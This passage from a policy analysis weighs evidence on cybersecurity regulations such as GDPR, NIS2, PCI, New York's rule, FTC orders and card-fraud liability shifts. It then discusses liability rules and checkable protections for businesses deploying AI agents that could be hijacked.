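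The evidence on attacks is ambiguous. According to DataIQ's *GDPR fuels fall in cyber attacks, government claims*, the share of British businesses that identified a breach or attack in the previous year fell from 43% to 32% in the 2019 survey, the first after the GDPR took effect. But among businesses that identified any, the typical number rose from four to six. Attackers may simply have concentrated on fewer targets.

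The EU's second network-security directive, NIS2, requires firms in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to report serious incidents. It also makes their senior managers responsible for meeting these requirements. EU countries were supposed to apply it from October 2024, but many were late.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveys these sectors each year. Its *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* reports that median security spending doubled from €0.7m to about €1.4m in 2023, before the directive applied. Firms may have been preparing for it. But security's share of IT spending rose only from 7.1% to 9%, so most of the increase came from larger IT budgets, and the newer sample may have contained larger firms. HaystackID's *ENISA 2025 NIS Investments Report* gives the next edition's median as €1.5m.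 That edition, ENISA's *NIS Investments 2025* (2025), covered 1,080 professionals, 83% of them at large enterprises. Spending was therefore roughly flat around the time the directive should have started to increase it.

A comparison in the 2024 edition also gives little evidence that the first directive raised security spending a lot. DataGuidance reports that sectors newly covered by NIS2 were already spending about as much on security as those covered by the first directive since 2018. If the effect had been large, the older group should have been spending more, unless the newer sectors had other reasons to spend.

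### Standards, orders and legal protection

The card industry's PCI standard applies by contract to any business that handles card data. Some of its rules are very specific, such as the ban on keeping a card's security code after the bank has approved the purchase. If a shop breaks the standard, its bank can charge it fees, particularly after a breach. Because PCI covers nearly everyone who takes cards, it is hard to find similar businesses outside it to compare. A business can also pass an assessment and still be breached. Target passed one in September 2013, about two months before hackers began stealing its customers' card numbers.

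New York's financial regulator has required banks, insurers and other licensed firms to run a security programme since 2017. Every year, senior executives must certify that their firm complies or acknowledge that it does not. Later amendments, the last of which took effect in November 2025, require multi-factor authentication for almost anyone who logs in to a firm's systems. A researcher could compare New York's firms with firms elsewhere, but a national bank probably uses the same login system everywhere, which would hide part of the rules' effect.

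The Federal Trade Commission can issue orders against individual firms, which typically last 20 years and require a security programme and an outside assessment every two years. In 2018 an appeals court threw out the order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it demanded reasonable security without telling the firm what to do. The commission's orders have since required more specific protections. Their effect is hard to measure because a firm usually receives an order after a security failure, and the British survey suggests that such firms tend to spend more anyway.

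Ohio instead rewards firms that follow security standards. Since 2018, a firm whose written security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has had a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach. If the defence succeeds, the victims bear the loss. The defence is worth only as much as the lawsuits would have cost the firm. If liability losses were as rare as in Verizon's insurance claims and of typical size, it would save a firm about $1,400 per incident on average, too little to pay for a security programme. A firm that fears a rare multimillion-dollar settlement might value the defence much more.

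### How the evidence compares

| Lever | Evidence of more spending or protection | Evidence of fewer losses |
|---|---|---|
| UK scam refunds | Moderate: firms' own accounts, with the largest changes where liability rose most | Moderate: scams down 21%, but some probably moved elsewhere |
| US chip shift | Strong: chip use rose from under 5% to nearly 90% | Mixed: counterfeits fell on one type of debit network only |
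| Hospital attestation | Moderate: attestation required a risk analysis, which hospitals reported themselves | Moderate: fewer outside breaches, but no continued improvement |
| GDPR | Weak to moderate: about half of staff recalled higher spending | Weak: fewer firms reported attacks, but those that did reported more |
| Bank liability for unauthorised payments | Weak: American banks spent less than British ones | Weak: they also suffered less fraud |
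| NIS2 | Weak: spending rose before it applied, then levelled off | None yet |

The table covers only measures that have figures above, so omitting PCI, New York's rule, FTC orders and Ohio's law doesn't mean they failed.

Payment rules rank first partly because fraud is easy to count. A bank records every refund, whereas a hospital may never learn what happened to a stolen record. The ranking therefore reflects how much is known about each policy as well as how well it works. Still, the payment rules had two advantages that a regulator could copy. They made a particular firm pay for a particular loss, and the chip shift also made that liability depend on whether a protection was in place, which anyone could see.

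### Protections that a rule for agents could name

A hijacked agent resembles a customer tricked by a scammer in some respects. In both cases, the payment system carries out an order from someone with valid access. Britain made payment firms share the loss from these scams because they can spot suspicious patterns and delay a payment. A payment processor could also spot and delay suspicious refunds from the furniture shop's agent, but the British rule covers only consumers, very small businesses and charities, and applies to bank transfers, not card refunds.

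The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports that participants in a workshop on agents saw value in deciding in advance who is responsible for each part of an agent's work. They expected platforms to restrict agents and demand strict proof of identity if platforms were liable, and customers to adopt agents cautiously if customers were liable. These are predictions, but they are consistent with what British payment firms did.

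Liability shifts and mandates both need protections that can be checked, by a court or insurer after the event in the case of liability, and by an inspector beforehand in the case of a mandate.

| Protection | How easily an outsider can check it | Who can apply it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens that soon expire | Easily, from the token's settings | Tool vendor, by making them the default |
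| Refunds only to the card used for the purchase | Easily, with a test refund | Payment processor |
| Connections only from approved internet addresses | Easily, with a test connection | Tool vendor builds it, deployer lists the addresses |
| Daily limit on payments | Easily, from the account's settings | Deployer sets it, payment processor enforces it |
| Up-to-date list of agents and credentials | Partly, since an auditor may miss agents that are not on it | Deployer |
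| Human approval of large payments | Partly, since the step may exist while nobody pays attention | Deployer |
| Least privilege as a general duty | With difficulty, since the right access depends on the task | Deployer |
| Resistance to prompt injection | With difficulty, through repeated testing | Model provider |

The first four are the best candidates because the tool vendor or payment processor can build each of them once for thousands of customers, while every deployer would have to write its own list of agents.

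A rule structured like the chip rule would suit expiring tokens. When a thief used a stolen permanent key, the tool vendor would pay if it had offered only permanent keys, and the deployer would pay if it had turned down expiring tokens. The rule would also have to phase out permanent keys. Otherwise thieves would look for the old keys, just as counterfeiters kept using the magnetic stripe. The limits on refunds and payments would still be necessary, because expiring tokens do little against prompt injection.

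A liability shift can lead a deployer to buy protection without making it pay for all the harm. In the earlier example, the furniture shop won't pay $5,000 a year to cut the chance of a thief misusing its agent's mailbox from 10% to 2%, because $300,000 of the harm would fall on outsiders and only $20,000 on the shop. Suppose the shop had to compensate outsiders only if it went without the protection. With the protection, its expected cost would be $5,400 a year, including its own remaining losses. Without it, the expected cost would be higher if the compensation exceeded $34,000, about a ninth of the outsiders' loss. A small firm might be able to pay $34,000 even if $300,000 would bankrupt it.

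But the shop would have no reason to do more than the rule lists. Outsiders would still lose $6,000 a year on average, with no claim. The listed protection might also become outdated while firms kept buying it only to comply. And the threat of liability works only if victims can trace their losses to the agent. A rule could address that by presuming that a deployer without adequate logs is responsible, which would also remove the advantage firms gain from careless record-keeping under notification laws.

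General duties are better suited to review after an incident. A regulator could ask whether the furniture shop had any reason to let a refund agent read its whole mailbox, but it couldn't write one list of permissions that fits every shop. A fixed pass mark on a test of resistance to prompt injection would probably favour models trained to pass that test.

### What EU and US rules now ask for

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, giving a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also ship products with secure default settings, protect them against unauthorised access and supply security updates.

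The act would normally cover an agent sold as software. It generally doesn't cover a purely online service unless the service is part of a product, though NIS2 may cover the provider. The act's duties fall mainly on manufacturers, so it could improve the settings a tool offers but wouldn't stop a furniture shop from giving its agent too much access. Its main duties haven't taken effect, so nobody can have measured yet whether they work.

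In the United States, NIST is studying how firms should identify agents and control what they can access, through its project on agent identity and authorisation. NIST's standards are voluntary for private firms, but customers can write them into contracts and legislatures can refer to them, as Ohio did with NIST's general security frameworks. A standard for agents could therefore affect liability without a new federal mandate, if it were specific enough for a court to tell whether a firm had followed it.
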